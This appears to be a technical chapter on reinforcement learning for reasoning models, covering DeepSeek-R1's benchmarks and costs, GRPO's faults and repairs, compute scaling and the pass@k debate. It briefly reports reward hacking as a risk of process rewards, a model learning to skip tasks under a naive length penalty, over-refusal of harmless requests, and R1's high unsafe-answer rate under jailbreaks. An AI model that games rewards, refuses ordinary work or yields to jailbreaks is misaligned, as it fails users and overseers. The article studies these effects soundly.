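R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on some tests, leading by 9 points on the Chinese Olympiad and 4 points on GPQA. DeepSeek marks both leads as statistically significant but doesn't explain them. One possible cause is that R1-Zero trained with a limit of 65,536 tokens for its last 2,200 steps, while R1's reasoning stage stayed at 32,768. The language reward and the edited style may also have lowered R1's accuracy.

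### R1 and o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1, which was stronger than the one OpenAI had described in September. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 2,061 | 2,029 |
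| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o1 were about equal in mathematics and contest programming, and o1 was better at science questions, code editing and factual recall. The Codeforces comparison is the least reliable, since OpenAI's own simulation had given o1 a rating of only 1,673. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take so long to run.

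Results were similar on contests held after V3-Base's training data ended. On the 2024 AMC 12, the contest American students take to qualify for the AIME, R1 scored 143.7 out of 150 and o1 scored 141.0. On the 2025 AIME, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average and o1 solved 12.0. Students qualify for the national Olympiad on their AMC score plus ten times their AIME score. R1's total was 256.7 and o1's was 261.0, both above the threshold of 251.5. The average human total was 123.7.

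DeepSeek also tested R1 on 366 problems from 93 contests held in 2024, though some of the problems may have appeared online before the training data cutoff. R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, even though the 16 answers together used more tokens than R1.

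### The cost

DeepSeek first published an estimate of R1's training cost in the *Nature* paper, as CTV News reported. It assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero belongs in the total because R1's cold start used its solutions. Training R1 itself took less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero.

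The $294,000 total leaves out pretraining the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American. In Fortune (2025), the investor Gavin Baker called the $6 million figure "wildly misleading" as a price for R1, because DeepSeek had excluded earlier research and experiments. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates for the base model range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The $294,000 is therefore best read as the cost of adding reasoning to a strong existing model. It was also small compared with what developers spent on reinforcement learning for later models.

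### Six smaller models

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on the same 800,000 samples, without any reinforcement learning, and released them with R1:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 53.1% |
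| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% | 57.5% |

(The number at the end of each Qwen name, and in the middle of the last Llama name, is the size in billions of parameters.)

Even the smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o on the AIME (28.9% against 9.3%). In programming, it had a higher Codeforces rating than GPT-4o (954 against 759) but a much lower LiveCodeBench score (16.9% against 32.9%). DeepSeek's account of the data shows that the reasoning samples used to train the distilled models came from Dev2, before R1 was finished, although DeepSeek describes the samples as R1's outputs. Dev3, a much larger model trained on the same samples, scored 78.1% on the AIME, only 5.5 points more than the 32-billion-parameter distilled model.

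To find out whether a small model could do as well by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B much as it had trained R1-Zero, for more than 10,000 steps:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME, vote among 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

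Reinforcement learning brought the model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, but the distilled model scored much higher on every test. Guo and colleagues conclude that small models improve more through distillation from a stronger model than through their own reinforcement learning. They add that surpassing human abilities may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

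This advice applies only to developers who have a teacher model to distill from. The comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the much larger model that found the solutions. It also tests R1-Zero's recipe rather than R1's, because the 32-billion-parameter model had no cold start before its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the small models substantially, but left this to other researchers.

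### Two approaches that failed

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried both of the more elaborate methods that outsiders had suspected were behind o1. Guo and colleagues say they abandoned process reward models partly because of the risk of reward hacking and the extra resources needed for retraining. They also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps. They still found such models useful for ranking finished answers. *DeepSeekMath* had obtained its best results with process rewards, but on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and in a much smaller run, where the policy had less opportunity to exploit them.

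The other attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. DeepSeek prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags. A value model then guided a search through possible next steps, and DeepSeek trained both models on the answers the search found before repeating the process. A language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than the few dozen legal moves a chess player has. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could expand each step, which sometimes left it stuck on a mediocre solution. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its errors made the whole search worse. Search did improve answers with a value model that was already trained, but repeated rounds of search and training didn't keep improving the model.

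DeepSeek published no scores for either attempt and cautions that its failures don't prove the methods can't work. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the same month, didn't use them either.

### Peer review in *Nature*

*Nature* published the R1 paper on 17 September 2025. Scientific American describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human, clarified technical details such as the kinds of training data, and added information about safety. Tunstall, one of the reviewers, called the review "a very welcome precedent" because outsiders would struggle to judge a system's risks if its developer kept the process private.

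The paper's tone changed only partly. The published version still presents the "aha moment" as a sign of the model's "self-evolution". After publication, Kambhampati told Science News that people still read too much human thinking into the model's outputs.

The safety results are more informative. DeepSeek put 1,120 risky questions to several models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training:

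| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The filter searches conversations for risky keywords and sends those it flags to DeepSeek-V3 for review. It runs on DeepSeek's own service, but people who download R1 have to build their own filter. V3 is the fairest comparison for R1 without the filter, because the results for o1 and GPT-4o include any protections OpenAI applies. Guo and colleagues rate R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That rating is reasonable for direct questions, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

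## Repairing the algorithm and raising the compute (2025 and 2026)

DeepSeek released R1's parameters and described its training, but withheld the data and training code. While trying to recreate them, other groups found several faults in GRPO. By late 2026, some developers were using more computing time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

### Reproducing R1

The AI company Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project in January 2025 to reproduce DeepSeek's whole recipe for R1 with public data and code. The project got furthest with distillation, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 350,000 checked solutions written by R1. The resulting model did about as well on most tests as DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size. This confirmed DeepSeek's claim about distillation but didn't test the reinforcement learning that had produced R1.

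Small "zero" replications start from a base model, as R1-Zero did. For TinyZero, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley trained models to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 5 and 9 can reach 43 with 9 × 5 − 2. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to try a combination, check it and try another, for about $30 of computing time. A 0.5-billion-parameter model only guessed and stopped. DeepSeek had needed about 32 billion parameters before its method worked, but its problems were much harder than Countdown.

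Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on competition problems for 27 hours on eight GPUs. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% before this training to 43.3%, or 13 of the 30 problems in that year's two exams.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, another replication from early 2025, used plain PPO with no KL penalty on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek had used in its own small-model experiment. It slightly beat DeepSeek's AIME result in about a tenth of the training steps. ReFT had collapsed without the penalty, but this result shows that removing it does not always cause collapse. Liu and colleagues also dropped the penalty, arguing that in RLHF it mainly keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, whereas a rule that compares answers is equally accurate everywhere.

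### Length bias and difficulty bias

GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the objective by the rollout's length. Suppose half of a group is correct, so every wrong rollout has an advantage of −1. Each token then gets a weight of −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as strongly, and the policy drifts towards longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, training favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger positive weight.

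Liu and colleagues call this the length bias. They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, some of which predate GRPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

The difficulty bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.24 when 1 of 16 rollouts is correct and 0.5 when 8 are. The division raises the first problem's influence from about a quarter of the second's to about half. The same division gave R1's language reward so much influence on problems the model had mastered.

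Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. It also divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of by each answer's actual length.

Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but after the reward began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with about the same accuracy overall. The repair therefore mainly reduced token use. Because the experiment removed both divisions together, it doesn't show how much the difficulty bias matters.

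The result also weakens the popular reading that R1-Zero's answers grew because the model was learning to think for longer, since the objective would have lengthened wrong answers anyway. Some of the growth probably did come from learning to think for longer, because answers also grew under the repaired objective.

Developers have since started to penalise length directly. Reflection AI, an American company, penalised its model Beam for each token. Its technology chief, Ioannis Antonoglou, warned in an interview with Marshall (2026), *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a model trained with a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task". This could happen under GRPO if all 16 rollouts fail, because they then differ only in length and the shortest failure gets the highest advantage. Antonoglou said that a very large amount of reinforcement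 learning overcame the problem.

### Wasted groups and shrinking variety

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and these uniform groups become more common as the policy solves more of its training problems. If 40% of the groups in a batch of 512 groups are uniform, only about 307 contribute to the update.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addressed this in *DAPO*. Their program discards uniform groups and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full. They added this and four other changes to GRPO one after another, again starting from Qwen2.5-32B:

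| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore rollouts cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Weight every token in the batch equally | 42% |
| Replace uniform groups | 50% |

Replacing uniform groups gave the largest gain, though the order of the changes may have affected how much each one added. Weighting tokens equally, another remedy for the length bias, added only one point. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model and what it described as GRPO. That is 17 points above the first row, so details missing from DeepSeek's description must have mattered a great deal.

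The higher clipping limit is a remedy for shrinking variety. As training proceeds, the policy often becomes so sure of its next token that all its rollouts look alike, and then it stops finding new solutions. Researchers measure the variety by the entropy of the next-token distribution:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06.

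Clipping speeds up the loss of variety because it limits the relative change in a token's probability. With ε at 0.2, the objective gives no further reward for raising a probability of 0.01 above 0.012 in one round. A token at 0.9 would reach its limit only at 1.08, which is impossible, so common tokens have no effective upper limit. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability and left the lower one at 0.8 times, and entropy stopped collapsing. DeepSeek went much further, using an ε of 10 for R1.

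A long training run does not always reduce the variety of a model's output. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the average of −log *p* over the tokens Beam sampled, which estimates the entropy, rose from 0.37 to 0.50 during training. It rose slightly in the reasoning, from 0.63 to 0.69, but fell from 0.25 to 0.06 in the final answers, so the answers became more predictable while the reasoning stayed varied. The company changed the mixture of tasks five times during the run, which may account for part of the overall rise.

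Reflection AI also tackled uniform groups before training began. It started with several million checkable tasks and kept nearly one million, discarding those the model almost always or almost never solved.

### Unstable ratios in mixture-of-experts models

Most large models in this section are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Most of Beam's layers have 256 experts and use 8 per token, so each token uses only 23 billion of the model's 501 billion parameters.

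Mixture-of-experts routing destabilizes GRPO's probability ratios. A small parameter update can make the router pick different experts for a token, and the token's probability may then jump. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) found that about 10% of the chosen experts changed with every update in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GRPO trained the model properly only with routing replay, a workaround that records the experts used during sampling and forces the same choice during training.

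GSPO replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole rollout:

*s* = (π(*y* | *x*) / π_old(*y* | *x*))^(1/*L*)

This is the geometric mean of the *L* token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token rollout has a ratio of 1.4 and the rest stay at 1, the mean is about 1.0003. The mean moves so little that the clipping limits have to be tight, so Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.9997 and 1.0004. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens that each became 0.1% more likely, GRPO's token ratios never reached a limit, but GSPO would clip the entire rollout.

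With GSPO, the Qwen3 model trained stably without routing replay and scored higher than with GRPO for the same compute, even though GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. This suggests that many of GRPO's token-level corrections were noise. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. Reflection AI still used routing replay for Beam, where sampling and training run as separate programs.

### Equal credit for every token

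GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. One choice of method may decide whether a solution succeeds, but the equals signs and routine algebra around it get the same credit.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, prove that the information a token carries about the reward can't exceed the entropy at that position. For example, if the model was certain to write "5" after "2 + 3 =", then seeing that token reveals nothing about whether the final answer will be right. This means a token chosen with near certainty can't be important, but it doesn't mean that every high-entropy token is.

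They then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on one subset of tokens at a time, splitting the tokens by entropy and by whether the rollout was correct. Among correct rollouts, training only on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same AIME accuracy as training only on high-entropy tokens. Its pass@32 was also 12% lower, and its pass@256 fell below the base model's. Among wrong rollouts, high-entropy tokens had a smaller advantage, with training about 1.5 times faster.

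Equal credit is less wasteful than it sounds because the policy gradient already concentrates learning on uncertain tokens. The update to a token's score is proportional to *A*(1 − *p*), where *A* is the advantage and *p* is the token's probability. This factor is 0.01*A* at *p* = 0.99 and 0.7*A* at *p* = 0.3.

This may be why HAPO, a further correction proposed by He and colleagues, brings only modest gains. It raises the size of the advantage for tokens with above-average entropy and lowers it for the rest. With their settings, the adjustment never exceeds 10% of the original advantage, so an advantage of 1.73 stays between 1.56 and 1.90. They describe the results as competitive with other entropy-based methods. Researchers have explained the problem of equal credit better than they have repaired it, unlike the problem of uniform groups.

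### Sampling and training side by side

As runs grew, engineering became as important as the training objective. Sampling takes most of the training time because a model must generate a rollout one token at a time but can process a finished one all at once. Rollouts also differ in length. If 15 rollouts in a group take two minutes and the last takes twenty, a program that waits for the whole group leaves most of its GPUs idle.

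The common solution in 2026 is asynchronous training. One set of GPUs samples continuously, another updates the policy with whatever rollouts have finished, and the system regularly copies the new parameters to the samplers. Beam's system kept 110,000 rollouts in progress and needed 12 seconds to update the samplers.

The drawback is that the data is stale. Beam's tokens came from a policy that was, on average, five versions older than the one being trained. That lag isn't extreme, since R1-Zero's rollouts were 7.5 updates old on average because it reused each large batch for 16 updates.

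The two sets of GPUs also compute slightly different probabilities even when they hold the same parameters. The sampling program is built for speed and may round numbers differently or add them in another order, so it might give a token a probability of 0.500 where the training program calculates 0.501. GRPO's ratio is based on the assumption that the sampler's probabilities are those of π_old, but the two now differ slightly.

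In principle, the trainer can correct for this exactly by multiplying each rollout's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, but the correction fails on long answers. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists this failure among the main difficulties of frontier training. If the probabilities differ by 0.1% on each token, always in the same direction, the ratio reaches about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens, and that one rollout would outweigh the rest of the batch. Developers instead correct each token separately and cap the ratio. For mixtures of experts, they add routing replay, because a rounding difference can send a token to another expert.

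### Fitting a curve to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's 2024 curve for o1 had no compute figures on its axis. The first large public study of the question appeared in October 2025. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, nearly three times what DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero and R1 together, and on newer GPUs. They fitted the accuracy on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

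*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the accuracy before training, *C* is the compute, and *A* here means the accuracy ceiling, not the advantage. At *C*_mid the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. With *B* = 2, the model reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times *C*_mid. The curve flattens as compute grows, unlike the straight line on o1's logarithmic axis.

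Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its extrapolation closely matched the accuracy over the next 50,000. A developer can therefore compare recipes in short runs and estimate which will perform best in a long one. The recipe that leads early doesn't always finish best, because a recipe can learn quickly and still level off at a low accuracy.

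The paper's recipe, ScaleRL, combines asynchronous training with several of the repairs above. Most changes to how the loss is averaged or the advantages are scaled affected the speed of learning but had little effect on the ceiling, the accuracy that more training cannot exceed. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely in both the generation and training programs reduced the rounding differences between their probabilities and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

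The curve describes new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so a developer can't use it to predict how far the skill will carry over to other tasks. Beam offers some evidence about this. Reflection AI trained it only on mathematics, science and programming contests for about a quarter of the run, then only on software engineering for another 13%. Neither phase lowered scores in the field it left out. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1% to 57.9% during a stretch of training with no search tasks.

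Reflection AI reports that Beam's scores showed "no sign of a plateau". This is consistent with the S-shaped curve, because a run can end before its curve flattens and the company kept changing the tasks. It added harder software problems 83% of the way through the run. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Beam's score rose from 35% shortly before that change to 41% at the end.

### More compute than pretraining

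Lambert compares the two stages for three models, counted in GPU-hours:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

R1's figure includes the training of R1-Zero. R1's own 41,000 GPU-hours were only about 1.5% of pretraining.

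The Beam row is consistent with Reflection AI's report, which lists just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs for pretraining and four weeks on 10,500 GPUs for reinforcement learning. This comparison leaves out an intermediate stage in which the company trained Beam on selected data and longer texts. The reinforcement learning stage produced over 100 million rollouts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero's training.

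The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is the least certain, because its developer, Thinking Machines Lab, reported only how long pretraining took, and Lambert had to estimate the number of GPUs. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's progress to both "a large, unified RL run" and more efficient pretraining. The small amount of compute used for pretraining explains most of the ratio, since by Lambert's figures the model's reinforcement learning took only about 6% as many GPU-hours as Beam's.

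GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the calculations. Lambert points out that GPUs do fewer calculations per hour when generating rollouts token by token than in pretraining. Compute has still clearly shifted toward post-training. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, pretraining fell from 67% of all compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%.

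A larger run doesn't guarantee a better model. Marshall notes that, by the company's own scores, Beam was behind the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks.

### Training specialists and merging them

R1 was trained in successive stages, and each could undo some of what the model had learned in an earlier one. In 2026 several developers switched to training specialist models in parallel. According to Lambert, they fine-tune one shared model, then train a copy of it by reinforcement learning for each field, and finally merge the copies by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the method, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the models trained this way.

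Ordinary distillation, as in R1's smaller models, trains the student on texts the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollout and the specialist for that field grades every token. A common choice for the grade is:

*A*ₜ = log π_teacher(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − log π_student(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the grade is +1.10 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives 0.05 and the student gives 0.5, the grade is −2.30. The student learns what to do after its own mistakes, which rarely occur in a teacher's texts. It also gets a signal for every token, which a verifier can't provide. The verifiable rewards are used earlier, to train the teachers.

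Reflection AI built Beam this way, from specialists in agentic tasks (where a model uses tools over many steps) and safe behaviour. Using a safety teacher with 501 billion parameters instead of 100 billion cut refusals of harmless requests by 48.7%.

Thinking Machines Lab combined skills by training on everything in one run instead of merging. Beam's agentic specialist kept its mathematics scores while training only on software, so training in one field doesn't always damage another. The published results don't show whether merging or a single run is better, because no developer has reported both for the same model and budget.

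### Mathematics by the end of 2026

Raschka (2026), in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up*, observes that almost all current language models are reasoning models or have a reasoning mode. Their mathematical ability has advanced far beyond the AIME, where R1 and o1 solved about four in five problems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training. By the end of 2026, AI models had settled research problems that had been open for decades.

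The developers of these models have said little about how they trained them. OpenAI credited its Olympiad result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, but did not describe the rewards. The best-documented training runs, such as Beam's, produced models that are not the strongest in mathematics. Reinforcement learning very probably contributed to the new proofs, but outsiders can't tell how much of it used verifiable rewards and how much used learned judges.

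## Whether the training adds ability or brings out what is there

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become reliable at problems it used to solve only occasionally. Pass@1 rises in both cases, so the increase doesn't show which happened.

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, tested this question using pass@*k*. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they gave RLVR-trained models and the original models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. The paper concludes that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce,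 and doesn't teach it new ones. *DeepSeekMath* had reported early signs of this in 2024, but only for one model and two benchmarks.

### The comparison

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to versions that another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers. They also included the trained models from the DAPO and Dr. GRPO papers. For code, they tested two models trained on programming problems. For visual reasoning, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on geometry problems with diagrams, then tested it on two sets of visual mathematics problems with the multiple-choice questions removed.

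The pattern was the same in all three fields. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. The DAPO and Dr. GRPO models started up to 30 points ahead of their base models on the AIME, but the base models overtook them as *k* increased.

The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

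Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run on competition problems, testing it on 821 new problems of the same kind and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

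Nearly all the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps. Pass@256 hardly changed over those steps, rising by a point on MATH-500, and most of its decline came later. Yue and colleagues write that base models do better than trained models at large *k* on every benchmark. That claim is too strong for their own data, because in their comparison of six algorithms, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ all finished slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the competition problems.

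By contrast, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, by fine-tuning it on R1's solutions, beat its base model at every *k*. This suggests that a teacher's solutions can add something the student's own attempts lack.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, the model solves A 95% of the time and never solves B.

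| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@*k* | Trained model, average pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model is about three times as likely to be right on a single attempt, but the base model does better from seven attempts on. A system that runs hundreds of attempts and checks each one, as OpenAI's did at the programming Olympiad, would do better with the base model because that model sometimes solves problem B.

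*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for why training would destroy the solution to B, even though no correct answer to it ever earns a bad score. With eight rollouts per group, about 85% of groups contain no correct answer when the success rate is 2%, and 92.3% when it is 1%. Those groups have zero advantage, so B contributes nothing to the update. But all problems share the same parameters, and updates from easier problems make the policy more certain of its usual approach, which fails on B. The correct solution then becomes rarer and may vanish before training has reinforced it often enough.

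Zhou tested this explanation by modifying GRPO. The modified version samples the base model eight times on each problem. If every attempt fails, it skips the GRPO update for that problem and only penalises the policy for moving away from the base model on it. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this gave higher pass@1 and better results over many attempts than ordinary GRPO. The experiment supports the idea that the losses fall on problems the base model rarely solves, but it doesn't show a way to solve problems the base model can't.

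A trained model's answers vary less, so Yue and colleagues sampled from it more randomly, until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still scored higher at large *k*. The account above also fits this result, because more randomness can't easily recover a solution whose probability has fallen almost to zero.

### Ability or lucky guessing

Pass@*k* counts a right answer regardless of how the model reached it. Each AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024. Guessing also favours the model with more varied answers, usually the base model.

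Yue and colleagues took this seriously. They removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves still crossed. They then read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%:

| Test | Base or original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 problems had a sound solution | 23 of 25 |
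| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

These samples are small, and soundness is hard to judge. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct is for a problem about what 900 residents of a town own. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts, so its sound method gives the right answer, 73, partly by luck.

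Code provides stronger evidence, since a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a guess. The original models also scored higher on code at large *k*. Guessing probably inflates the AIME counts without explaining the whole pattern.

A base model's failure to solve a problem is as hard to interpret as its success. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so failing them all doesn't show that it can't solve the problem. In principle, a language model can produce any solution, because it gives every token some probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even randomly chosen tokens would eventually produce a correct one. Whether a base model "could already" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts one is willing to count.

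### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

If RLVR mostly strengthens abilities a model already has, the habits that made R1-Zero famous, such as self-reflection, should also appear in its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues checked this in the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO. They ran the base model on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt template and used a keyword search and a language model to look for self-reflection in its responses.

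V3-Base already produced a fair amount of self-reflection before reinforcement learning. In one answer it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and in another it wrote "Aha!" before applying an identity. Nearly all the other base models tested also produced self-reflection. Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent in R1-Zero, but the answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without. The "aha moment" is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning creates a new way of reasoning.

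### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Surprising evidence on this side came from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the verifier with progressively worse ones. (*DeepSeekMath*'s lead author is a different Shao.) The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
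| The most common answer among 64 samples | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

A reward decided by a coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Most of the improvement must have come from something the model already had.

One existing habit that training may bring out is writing Python. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Under every spurious reward, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. Even without this training, making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8%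 to 15.2%.

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen, the effect nearly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models. Rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

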